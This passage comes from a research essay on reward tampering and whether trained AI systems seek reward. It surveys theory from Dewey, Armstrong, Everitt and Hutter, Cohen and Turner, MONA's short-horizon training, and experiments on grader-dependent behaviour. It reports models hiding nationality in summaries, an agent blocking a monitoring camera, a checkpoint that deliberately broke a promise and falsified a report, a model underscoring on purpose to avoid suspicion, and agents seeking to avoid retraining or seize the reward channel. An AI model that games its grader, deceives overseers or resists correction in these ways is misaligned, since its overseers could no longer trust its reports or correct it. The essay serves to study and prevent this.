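The second robot is protected because it predicts the dirt when it compares plans, whereas the first robot predicts the reading. Both use the same function, "the share of dirt removed", so theorems about which goals have a reward function don't distinguish them. Both can also maximise a number. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that an agent can replace a reward it never observes with its own estimate of that reward, without changing the expected utility of any plan, and the second robot can do this.

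Designers can raise the threshold of five steps. If altering the sensor takes c steps instead of one, altering it is worthwhile only beyond 5c steps. If the designer catches the robot altering the sensor and sends a penalty of 10 before the alteration takes effect, the threshold becomes 55 steps. But a robot that plans over thousands of steps will pass any of these thresholds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the general point that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions physically replace the implementation. It suggests making the reward function itself an agent that searches for cases where the system reports high reward and a person would not. That agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the one it checks.

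Changing the goal does not remove the incentive to tamper with the reward if the new goal is still sent to the agent as a signal. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent had no consistent reason to use the delusion box, because it calculated for itself how much it had learned. Suppose a designer gives a building-mapping robot the same goal, but an outside computer calculates how much each observation narrows down the possible floor plans and sends the robot the result as a reward between 0 and 1. Honest mapping earns 0.8 a step. If the robot can spend one step, earning nothing, to alter the link so that it receives 1 on every later step, it earns more by doing so whenever it has more than five steps left. It then has a reason to stop gathering knowledge, even though knowledge is still the designer's goal.

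Every goal that Bowling and colleagues call objective has this weakness, because the designer has to send it to the agent.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

The second robot is safer but harder to build, because its designer has to define dirt in terms of a model the robot has not yet learned. Several designs try to keep the convenience of a reward signal by treating it as evidence about the goal.

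Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. People don't want high rewards for their own sake, so a very intelligent agent of this kind will often work at cross-purposes to them. Dewey's alternative is a value learner, which starts out unsure which utility function is right and has a rule for what counts as evidence. After a history h, it gives an action a the value

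Σ P(h′ | ha) · Σ P(u | h′) · u(h′).

The first sum covers every complete history h′ that might follow, and the second covers every candidate utility function u. P(u | h′) is the probability that u is right, given everything that happens in h′.

The formula uses the beliefs that the agent would have at the end of each history. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges outcomes by its present beliefs, which make home and work equally likely, delivering to either place is worth 0.5, and finding out first lowers that to 0.4. Finding out first is worth 0.9 if the drone uses the beliefs it will have once it knows.

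A cleaning robot of this kind might have no reason to alter its sensor. The history h′ includes the alteration, and a sensible rule would ignore every reading that came after it. But Dewey's formula doesn't supply that rule. The designer has to write it, and it has to cover every way the robot could corrupt its evidence. The post points out that for any complete history, the second sum is just a number. The value learner is therefore an ordinary utility maximiser with one fixed utility function over histories, and whether it tampers with its sensor depends on that function.

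The post offers a test for designs in which people provide the evidence. A design is unsafe if pressing a hypothetical button that rewrites people's brains would have positive expected utility for the agent, even if the agent's job is only to label pictures. The proposed repair is to have the agent predict its future feedback with a model in which its own actions can't influence that feedback. This model would be false, and the post concedes that relying on it looks like doublethink. Approximations cause another problem. An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead may rewrite itself to keep looking at the same stretch of future as time passes.

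### A learner can steer what it learns

A robot that learns its goal while it works already has some values, and those values can affect which questions it asks. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection. His example is an agent unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, but the same numbers apply equally well to a cleaning robot.

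Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want ovens or windows cleaned. It has time to clean one oven or three windows, and each one it cleans is worth 1 if it is what the owner wants and 0 otherwise. If the robot doesn't ask, it cleans three windows, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

A naive robot uses its present values to judge what it would do after asking. If the answer is "ovens", it will clean one oven, which it now values at 0.5. If the answer is "windows", it will clean three windows, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. Dewey's formula avoids this mistake by using the values the robot would have after hearing each answer. One oven is then worth 1 and three windows are worth 3, for an average of 2, so the robot asks.

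But suppose the robot has worked out that its owner will say "ovens". Asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so even a robot that uses the better formula won't ask. If it had time for three ovens and only one window, it would try hard to get the answer "ovens". It might choose whom to ask, wait until that person was tired, or use leading questions. In an extreme case, it might take over the channel and answer the question itself.

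The robot goes wrong because it can foresee the evidence without believing it. Someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will convince them of rain should already expect rain. Armstrong applies the same rule to beliefs about values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. For any action the agent considers, the probability it expects, on average, to assign later to a utility function being right must equal the probability it assigns now. A robot that foresees the answer "ovens" must then already believe it, so cleaning windows without asking is worth nothing.

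That rule has a loophole, because some statements mix facts with values. Suppose the robot doesn't know which job is quick, and a reliable source is about to tell it that the owner wants whichever job is slow. Ovens and windows remain equally likely on average, so the rule holds. But listening lowers the robot's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not listen. Armstrong therefore requires the probabilities to balance given any fact, such as "windows are quick". This stronger rule closes the loophole in the example, but an agent that meets it must keep its beliefs about facts and values consistent across everything it might learn.

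### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter build a version of Armstrong's rule into a reinforcement learner. Their agent takes one action and receives one reward. It has two sets of beliefs: B predicts what will happen, including the reward it will actually receive, and C concerns which utility function is right, and so what an honest reward would be. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s),

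summed over states s, rewards r and utility functions u.

An agent that treats reward as evidence about which utility function is right seems to care about the state of the world, but without a further restriction it behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser. After receiving a reward r in state s, it keeps only the utility functions that assign r to s. The state is therefore worth r whichever of those functions is right, and the agent can still choose its evidence by seeking states that give high rewards.

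Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess agent, and a cleaning robot with the same numbers behaves even more strangely. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 2/3 to its owner disliking dirt and 1/3 to the owner liking it. It can leave a room alone, which is worth 0 either way, or empty its dust bag on the carpet, which is worth −1 to an owner who dislikes dirt and 1 to one who likes it. If it empties the bag and fixes its sensor at 1, the evidence will indicate that the owner likes dirt. The robot values this plan at 1 and carries it out, making the less likely goal look certain because that goal is easier to satisfy.

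The remedy is to let the agent take only actions for which B and C predict the same rewards in every state that might follow. With an honest sensor, both say that emptying the bag will bring −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. With the sensor fixed at 1, B predicts a reward of 1 for certain while C still gives it a probability of 1/3, so the robot may not do it. Everitt and Hutter prove that for the permitted actions the formula shrinks to

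V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

The reward has dropped out. Emptying the bag is now worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, and the robot leaves the carpet alone.

The restriction is attractive because nobody has to list the ways of tampering. The agent only compares two of its own predictions, which it can do even if its designers can't read its model of the world. It can still learn from what it observes. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. The restriction still allows some alterations. The reward in an untouched room is 0 under either hypothesis, so the robot could fix its sensor at 0 there, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

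Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, ten candidate utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. The ordinary agent always picked a state in which its sensor reported a reward of 3. The restricted agent worked out C from two states that the experimenters knew to be honest, then chose among the permitted actions. Under most settings, all the permitted actions were honest.

The simulation confirms the algebra, but the algebra doesn't solve the hard parts. Designers need situations in which they are sure the sensor is honest, and a list of utility functions that includes a good one. The proof covers only a single action, whereas the cleaning robot's incentive to tamper comes from the steps that follow. Some utility functions also favour tampering itself. If the list includes "the owner wants the reading to be high", the agent may value a false reading for its own sake.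 Everitt and Hutter consider limiting the list to functions of the world outside the sensor.

### Assistance games

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed doing without a reward signal. In their design, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot have the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot has to learn this from the person's actions.

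Suppose a robot has ten steps and thinks its owner is equally likely to want the kitchen or the hallway cleaned. Each step spent cleaning the right room is worth 0.8, and cleaning the wrong room is worth nothing. If the robot guesses, it expects a total of 4. If it spends one step asking, it expects 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. It could instead spend that step rigging its microphone so that every answer sounds like "kitchen". But it would know the answer was rigged and would still have to guess, with nine steps left, so it would expect only 3.6. The robot therefore has a reason not to tamper with its evidence, and the owner has a reason to teach it, because both gain when the robot understands what the owner wants.

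The result depends on how the robot models its evidence. It needs correct assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and it can't learn these from behaviour alone. It also has to keep track of what it has done to the microphone. Everitt and Hutter expect systems that learn from human actions or advice to have the same incentive as their reward learner, because these systems can also manipulate their inputs until an easier goal appears correct.

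### Can any observation separate the floor from the number?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) object to all these designs. When people send a large reward to mark that something is good, an agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

Their main example, which Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, assumes away the problem of measuring what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The "distal" hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis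 is that it equals the number the camera sees. Holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera distinguishes them, because the reward is then 1 even if the box displays a lower number, which shows that the distal hypothesis is false.

An engineer might hold up such papers during training and press a button to signal that they don't count. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button", which is slightly more complicated but fits just as well. Cohen thinks it might be worth testing whether many such tricks could make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for an agent to consider.

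For the cleaning robot, the hypotheses are that reward follows the dirt and that it follows the sensor. Let p be the probability that the robot gives to the sensor. Testing costs one step of cleaning, or 0.8. If reward does follow the sensor, the robot gains 0.2 on each of the remaining n − 1 steps. The test is worth making when

p × 0.2 × (n − 1) > 0.8, or n − 1 > 4/p.

If the robot is certain about the sensor, this gives the familiar threshold of five steps. The threshold rises to 401 steps at p = 0.01 and 4,001 at p = 0.001. Even a robot that thinks tampering is almost certainly useless will therefore try it if enough steps remain to benefit from the result.

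In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions. The first four imply that the agent would test the reward signal and then pursue it. The last two are needed to conclude that it would also overpower people to protect the signal.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How a critic can deny it |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of reward, at least as well as people do | It might perform well without thinking about reward |
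| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Designers can make it pessimistic, or keep it close to human behaviour |
| It has no strong initial bias against the proximal hypothesis | In a simple world, that hypothesis is far more complicated |
| Testing the hypotheses costs it little | With a short horizon, every test is expensive |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably do whatever theory can't rule out | Designers can seal it and its operator in a room |
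| It can beat a weaker agent in any contest that it is possible to win | AI may never become that capable |

Cohen answers the first denial by describing an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, each 50 times. To do well, the agent has to work out what raises the score and then do it. A critic can accept this and still doubt that the agent would treat its reward the same way when it already knows its job. How it would treat its reward in that case depends on what training produces.

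The second denial is better supported, because Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that fits it. The agent judges each plan by its worst result under any hypothesis it finds plausible. If reward might depend on the dirt, altering the sensor could waste a step, while cleaning earns 0.8 a step under either hypothesis. The robot therefore cleans at every horizon, as long as the dirt hypothesis stays plausible. Another design, the quantiliser, chooses at random from the better actions a person might take. Cohen worries that this would limit how capable it could become.

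Cohen concedes the third denial for chess, where "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than "I am on Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game and rewards me when a memory cell records a win". But an agent that works in the real world needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. This seems right about simplicity, but bias could also have other sources. For example, a designer who limits a value learner to utility functions about floors has set p to 0, so no horizon is long enough.

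The argument also affects reward maximisers and value learners differently. For a reward maximiser, the proximal hypothesis is true, and once the test shows this, the robot can stop cleaning for good. A value learner is trying to learn what its owner wants, and covering the sensor gives it no evidence about that, because the reading would be 1 whatever the owner wanted. It therefore stays as uncertain as before. If it can clean with an altered sensor, its best plan beyond the same threshold, 4/p, is to alter the sensor once and keep cleaning, in case its owner cares about the floor. This is much less bad, though it might not last if guarding the sensor and cleaning the floor competed for the same resources.

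So no observation can separate the two hypotheses, but that doesn't mean every agent must act on the wrong one. For an agent to act on the right one, something other than observation has to favour it. Cohen doubts that designers can provide this. An agent in an unknown world has to consider many hypotheses, and whether the evidence consists of rewards, advice or human actions, under some of them the goal will be the evidence itself. Cohen raises the same objection to scoring plans on the agent's beliefs, because this works only if the designers know what those beliefs mean, which in effect requires giving the agent a finished model of the world.

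The essay also puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 39% or more, using odds that Cohen considers optimistic. Most of those odds are guesses about laws and how developers will behave, so the figure does little to support the argument about signals.

### Training with a short horizon

Engineers have done most to test the fourth assumption. Below the threshold, altering the sensor earns less reward than cleaning, even for a robot that knows the alteration would work. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, shortens the horizon to a single step. The robot then compares 0.8 for cleaning with 0 for altering the sensor, and the later rewards of 1 don't affect its training.

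A horizon of one step is safer than a horizon of four, because designers won't know in advance how long the horizon must be before altering the reward signal yields more reward than cleaning. If the floor gets harder to clean and the reward for cleaning it falls to 0.5, altering the signal yields more at any horizon longer than two steps.

A robot trained this way would also never empty a full dust bag, since that takes a step and brings no reward until later. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, therefore adds a second reward, which an overseer gives immediately for each action based on how useful it looks for the future. If emptying the bag gets an approval of 0.9, it brings more reward than cleaning, so the robot learns to do it. Any foresight in the robot's behaviour comes from plans that the overseer understands and likes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such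 an agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It still has a reason to fool the overseer about its current action.

They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.
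- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as anyone could without knowing nationality.
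- In a grid, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. With a long horizon, the agent used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in one box as intended.

The grid also shows that when the overseer's approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was some horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

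One apparently sensible variation failed in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary. The summaries again came to encode nationality, because the approval rewarded whatever led to correct decisions. Approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good before it is carried out. If the cleaning robot's overseer approved of actions because they had led to high readings, the reward would depend on the sensor again.

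MONA doesn't prevent tricks that earn reward in one step, such as code that lists the expected answers to the tests. It removes an incentive to tamper, but a model might still tamper because of habits it acquired elsewhere. Metoyer's agents tampered even though solving the task would have earned more reward.

An agent trained this way also misses plans that people can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, and they doubt that it would have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to experts. They still think the method could exceed human performance. Cohen is more sceptical of training an agent on people's estimates of an action's value. The agent would take whatever action a person considered most promising, and Cohen thinks it would be no more capable than a good imitation of that person. The disagreement depends on how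 much better people are at recognising a good plan than at thinking of one. The difference is large for proofs, which people can check line by line, but may be small for chess moves.

### What would settle the point

An experiment could settle much of this for any particular kind of agent. Researchers would train the agent with an accurate sensor, so that "remove dirt" and "get high readings" fit its whole experience equally well. They would then give it an easy way to alter the sensor and vary how many steps it had left. An agent that pursues readings should begin to tamper near the threshold, while one that pursues clean floors should never tamper. The grid with the camera comes close to this design, but its main results come from an algorithm that calculates the best policy for the reward received, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show what a trained system would do.

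For designs that treat reward as evidence, someone would have to extend Everitt and Hutter's proof to many steps and a learned model of the world, then show that designers can keep the sensor out of the list of candidate goals when they can't interpret that model. If this is impossible, Cohen and colleagues are right about any long-term planner that learns its goal from a signal, and the remaining options are short horizons or pessimism.

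Both lines of work assume that the agent makes plans to maximise the quantity in its formula. As *Reward Function Design* explains, many trained agents instead judge a plan by a learned estimate of its reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A robot that has never altered its sensor hasn't been able to learn how much reward this would bring, so its estimate might be high or zero.

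## Whether systems trained on reward come to seek reward

The agents that use a delusion box or alter a dirt sensor maximise reward because theorists defined them that way. Engineers instead train a neural network by letting it act and using the reward to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This procedure does not specify reward as the network's goal. The trained system might aim at reward, at the task, or at something else that coincided with reward in training. The arguments about self-rewarding agents apply only if it aims at reward.

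### Reward as a chisel

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training on reward will probably not produce agents that mainly want reward. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimiser" only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating a pizza without eating it than eat the pizza without getting the reward.

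Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that adjust a policy directly. After the agent takes action a in state s, the simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the weights θ like this:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Each update takes the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of the action a, and multiplies it by G, the return that followed the action, and α, a fixed step size. The return only scales the update, so the policy doesn't have to observe, predict or represent it.

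Suppose a robot is equally likely to pick up rubbish, wander off or press the button that its trainer uses to send reward. It has one score for each action, all starting at 0, and a higher score makes the action more likely. The robot picks up rubbish and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of α = 1, the score for picking up rubbish rises by 2/3 and the other two fall by 1/3 each. The probability of picking up rubbish rises from 33% to 58%, and the probability of pressing the button falls from 33% to 21%. Pressing the button might have brought a reward of 100, but the robot didn't press it, so that reward had no effect.

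In Turner's metaphor, reward chisels habits of thought into an agent. If the robot was thinking about rubbish when it earned the reward, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to grab it. Later the robot may learn that the button sends the reward. By then it cares about rubbish, and pressing the button wouldn't put any away. Pressing it would also train the robot to press it again, so if the robot understood this, it would have a reason not to start. The robot might still want to control the button to stop its trainer from changing its values, but Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who would call that power-seeking, not reward-seeking.

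Textbook theorems seem to contradict this, because they guarantee that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that the theorems require the agent to try every possible action. A robot that did this would soon destroy itself. People don't learn this way either. If they did, everyone would end up crossing the world to take an extremely rewarding drug, but most people never try it.

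The argument is weaker on early exploration. If the robot in the example presses the button on its first try and gets a reward of 100, the score for pressing rises by about 67, and the robot will then do almost nothing else. Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. That may work for a physical button. It is harder with a language model when the automated grader that scores its answers makes mistakes on ordinary tasks, because the model can then get undeserved reward while doing those tasks.

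Earlier experiments with small agents fit Turner's view. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. It had learned a habit that coincided with reward, and it showed no sign of seeking the reward itself.

Turner concedes that agents may come to value reward in a secondary, weaker way, as some people do. Turner also concedes that if an agent trains on many unrelated tasks, all of them could strengthen thoughts about reward, while only mazes would strengthen thoughts about mazes. The essay doesn't analyse systems that learn from text before they learn from reward. Current language models meet both conditions, since they read about graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins and then train on a wide range of scored tasks. For these models,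 Turner's argument leaves the question more open than the essay's title suggests.

### The argument from selection

The usual argument that trained systems will seek reward is that training keeps whatever earns reward, so it should favour motives that aim at reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that most people try to have as many descendants as possible, since natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants. Selection for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours "get reward", "reach the goal" and "go to red things" equally.

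Real graders often make mistakes that favour a model that wants to pass tests over one that only wants to do the task. Suppose 50 of 1,000 coding tasks have faulty tests that reject correct programs. A model that only wants to write correct programs earns full marks on 950 tasks. A model that wants to pass the tests, whatever they check, could earn full marks on all 1,000, so training will favour it over the first. A model that wants to write correct programs but also has a habit of copying the expected answers whenever a test rejects its work could score just as well, so training need not produce a model that seeks reward.

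Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) develops this point. It builds on the "behavioural selection model", which asks of any motive whether the actions it leads to would cause training to preserve it. The model identifies three main families of motives that do as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want influence over how the system will behave once it is in use, or want something that leads directly to this influence, such as reward.
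- Schemers want something that this influence would help them achieve later, and pursue reward only as a means.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding and pleasing the reader in conversation, that together earn just as much.

Since all three families earn nearly the maximum reward, reward alone doesn't determine which one training produces. Redwood Research thinks training may favour simpler motives over kludges, because it can strengthen a single motive in every situation where that motive helps. A schemer also has a single goal, but it has to keep working out whether seeking reward serves that goal. If seeking reward always does so during training, this reasoning is never useful and may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. This argument is plausible but speculative. Nobody knows how strongly training favours simple motives, and *Fitness-Seekers* itself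 calls it far from certain that such systems will arise.

Systems that come to seek reward may not all seek the same thing. A reward-on-the-episode seeker seeks a high total reward for the current episode, the stretch of activity that shares a reward. A return-on-the-action seeker seeks only a high value for the return that training uses to reinforce its present action. Suppose an action can bring a reward of 2 immediately or 4 two steps later. At a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward adds only 1 to the action's return, so the return-on-the-action seeker chooses the 2. A reward-on-the-episode seeker that adds up undiscounted rewards chooses the 4. The two behave alike when there is a single reward at the end, as is standard for language models. Return-on-the-action seekers may be safer, because it would be almost impossible to seize power with one action. Redwood Research suggests that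 MONA, which uses a separate approval for each action, could produce them deliberately.

A deployment-influence seeker tries to remain in use and will give up reward to do so, which makes it harder to detect than a reward-seeker. Developers could look for reward-seekers with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside a sealed container. A model that seeks only reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that its developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker would behave well and pass. Developers who keep rejecting models that fail the test might therefore end up with an influence-seeker, or with a reward-seeker that has learned not to believe the offer.

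### Cheating and seeking reward are different

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that the designers did not intend, such as by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a blog post on research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, explains that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model might have a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without considering what the grader would reward. A reward-seeker might never cheat, because it expects the grader to reward honest work.

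A cheating model may also have understood its instructions differently from the people who wrote them. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of its ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five runs and lost them all. If the model had wanted to win by any means, the definition should not have made such a difference. However, a reward-seeker might also have stopped using the engine if it concluded from the definition that the grader would penalise engine use.

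Other cheating depends more clearly on the grader. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success causally influence whether it cheats. A fixed habit would not respond to such beliefs. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models to cheat on tasks where this did minor harm raised their rate of successful cheating from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm. The tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models may have learned a broad habit of exploiting graders without learning to want reward.

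A fall in cheating is not evidence that a model has stopped seeking reward. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. Better motives would explain this, but so would better graders, because a reward-seeker stops cheating when it expects cheating to reduce its reward. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) adds that when breaking a rule still increases reward after penalties from an imperfect monitor, training can teach a model to treat the rule as an obstacle.

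### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that tries to do what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's and see which the model follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing the model's beliefs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader prefers.

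Putting the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable test for reward-seeking. One checkpoint, a version of a model saved late in training, was asked for a random odd number alongside stray text about a grader that rewarded even ones. It answered 4, which looks like reward-seeking. But other models recognised such conflicts as tests and sided with the user because they thought the real grader would reward this.

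The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model. They wrote thousands of fake news articles, memos and academic papers claiming, for example, that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code. Training on these documents makes a model treat the claim as fact. The documents described only what people or graders preferred and never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model had no examples of that behaviour to copy.

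A single belief is still ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style might adopt it because it assumes users like it too. This happened in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. The final method therefore gives two parties opposite preferences and trains two copies of the model, with the preferences swapped in the second copy. Let f be a feature of the code, G the grader and D the other party. If R is the rate at which a copy's code has the feature, the grader gap is

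R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

Suppose f is the use of list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and the alternative is an ordinary loop. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be 0 for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that followed the other party. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds when averaging across tasks, because a rate near 100% has little room to rise. A move from 90% to 99% is 9 points, but it multiplies the odds by 11.

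The researchers first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

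The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style choices, two directions for each choice, and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

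On average, the later checkpoints followed the grader more. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed little, so the rise is unlikely to reflect a growing tendency to obey whichever party the documents mention. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less consistent on two other sets of tasks, one of which contained more realistic programming exercises.

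### Honesty that depends on the grader

Preferences about quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the task then turned out to be impossible without it.

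| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader wants the task finished | Breaks it if the grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale. In one transcript of its written reasoning, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and decided to make the promise and then break it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying a report to a regulator.

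The late checkpoint behaved very honestly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% would have concluded that training since the early checkpoint had made the model more trustworthy. This is the most worrying result in the study, because ordinary safety tests measure behaviour while the model believes somebody is checking for honesty.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had already judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly. The fake documents didn't mention the exploits the models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that learning to cheat also made the models more sensitive to the grader's preferences in general.

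These results count against the strongest reading of Turner's essay, on which reward-seeking should be rare without a special explanation. They don't show that the models meet Turner's own definition. The late checkpoint preferred the grader's wishes to its developers', but nobody offered it reward without a task. Breaking the promise also finished the task, so a strong drive to finish tasks could also have led a model to break it. That drive doesn't explain why the rate fell to 9% when only the beliefs changed, though the documents with the reversed preferences also said that the leadership wanted the task finished.

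### How far the result reaches

The o3 checkpoints came from a single run without safety training, and most of the tasks were short. Safety training might reduce the gap, or it might teach the model that graders reward honesty and leave its dependence on graders in place. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released to the public, had a gap of 33 points, so the tendency isn't confined to unfinished models.

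The method also has weaknesses. The models didn't always recall the implanted beliefs while working, especially on complicated tasks, so a small gap could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents had little effect. Differences between the documents might favour one party, although this couldn't explain why the gap grew when the documents stayed the same. Training on millions of words of fake documents could change the model in unintended ways. Future models might also recognise the beliefs as implanted.

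The definition covers two kinds of system that would be dangerous in different ways. A terminal reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Both follow a grader's preferences while it is watching, and the study can't tell them apart. But an instrumental seeker has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that no longer has power over it.

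Højmark and colleagues collect further evidence from Anthropic's system cards, the documents the company publishes about its models' behaviour. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader might check and adjusted their answers accordingly. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. Claude Mythos Preview got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

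The card for Claude Fable 5 has the most direct evidence. The model internally represented environments that were easier to exploit differently from those that were harder to exploit, and the difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which shows that awareness of the grader helped it earn reward. According to the card, however, the effects were mostly on superficial habits of style and presentation, and the suppression didn't lead to any serious misbehaviour.

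A model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it, just as a student can know that an exam will be marked and still care mainly about the subject. The Fable 5 result lies somewhere between awareness and wanting to please, since the awareness affected what the model did, but mainly in ways its developers might not mind.

### Systems that score themselves

None of these experiments gave a model direct control of its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* did, using two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did simple arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. They trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

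- In the control condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward.
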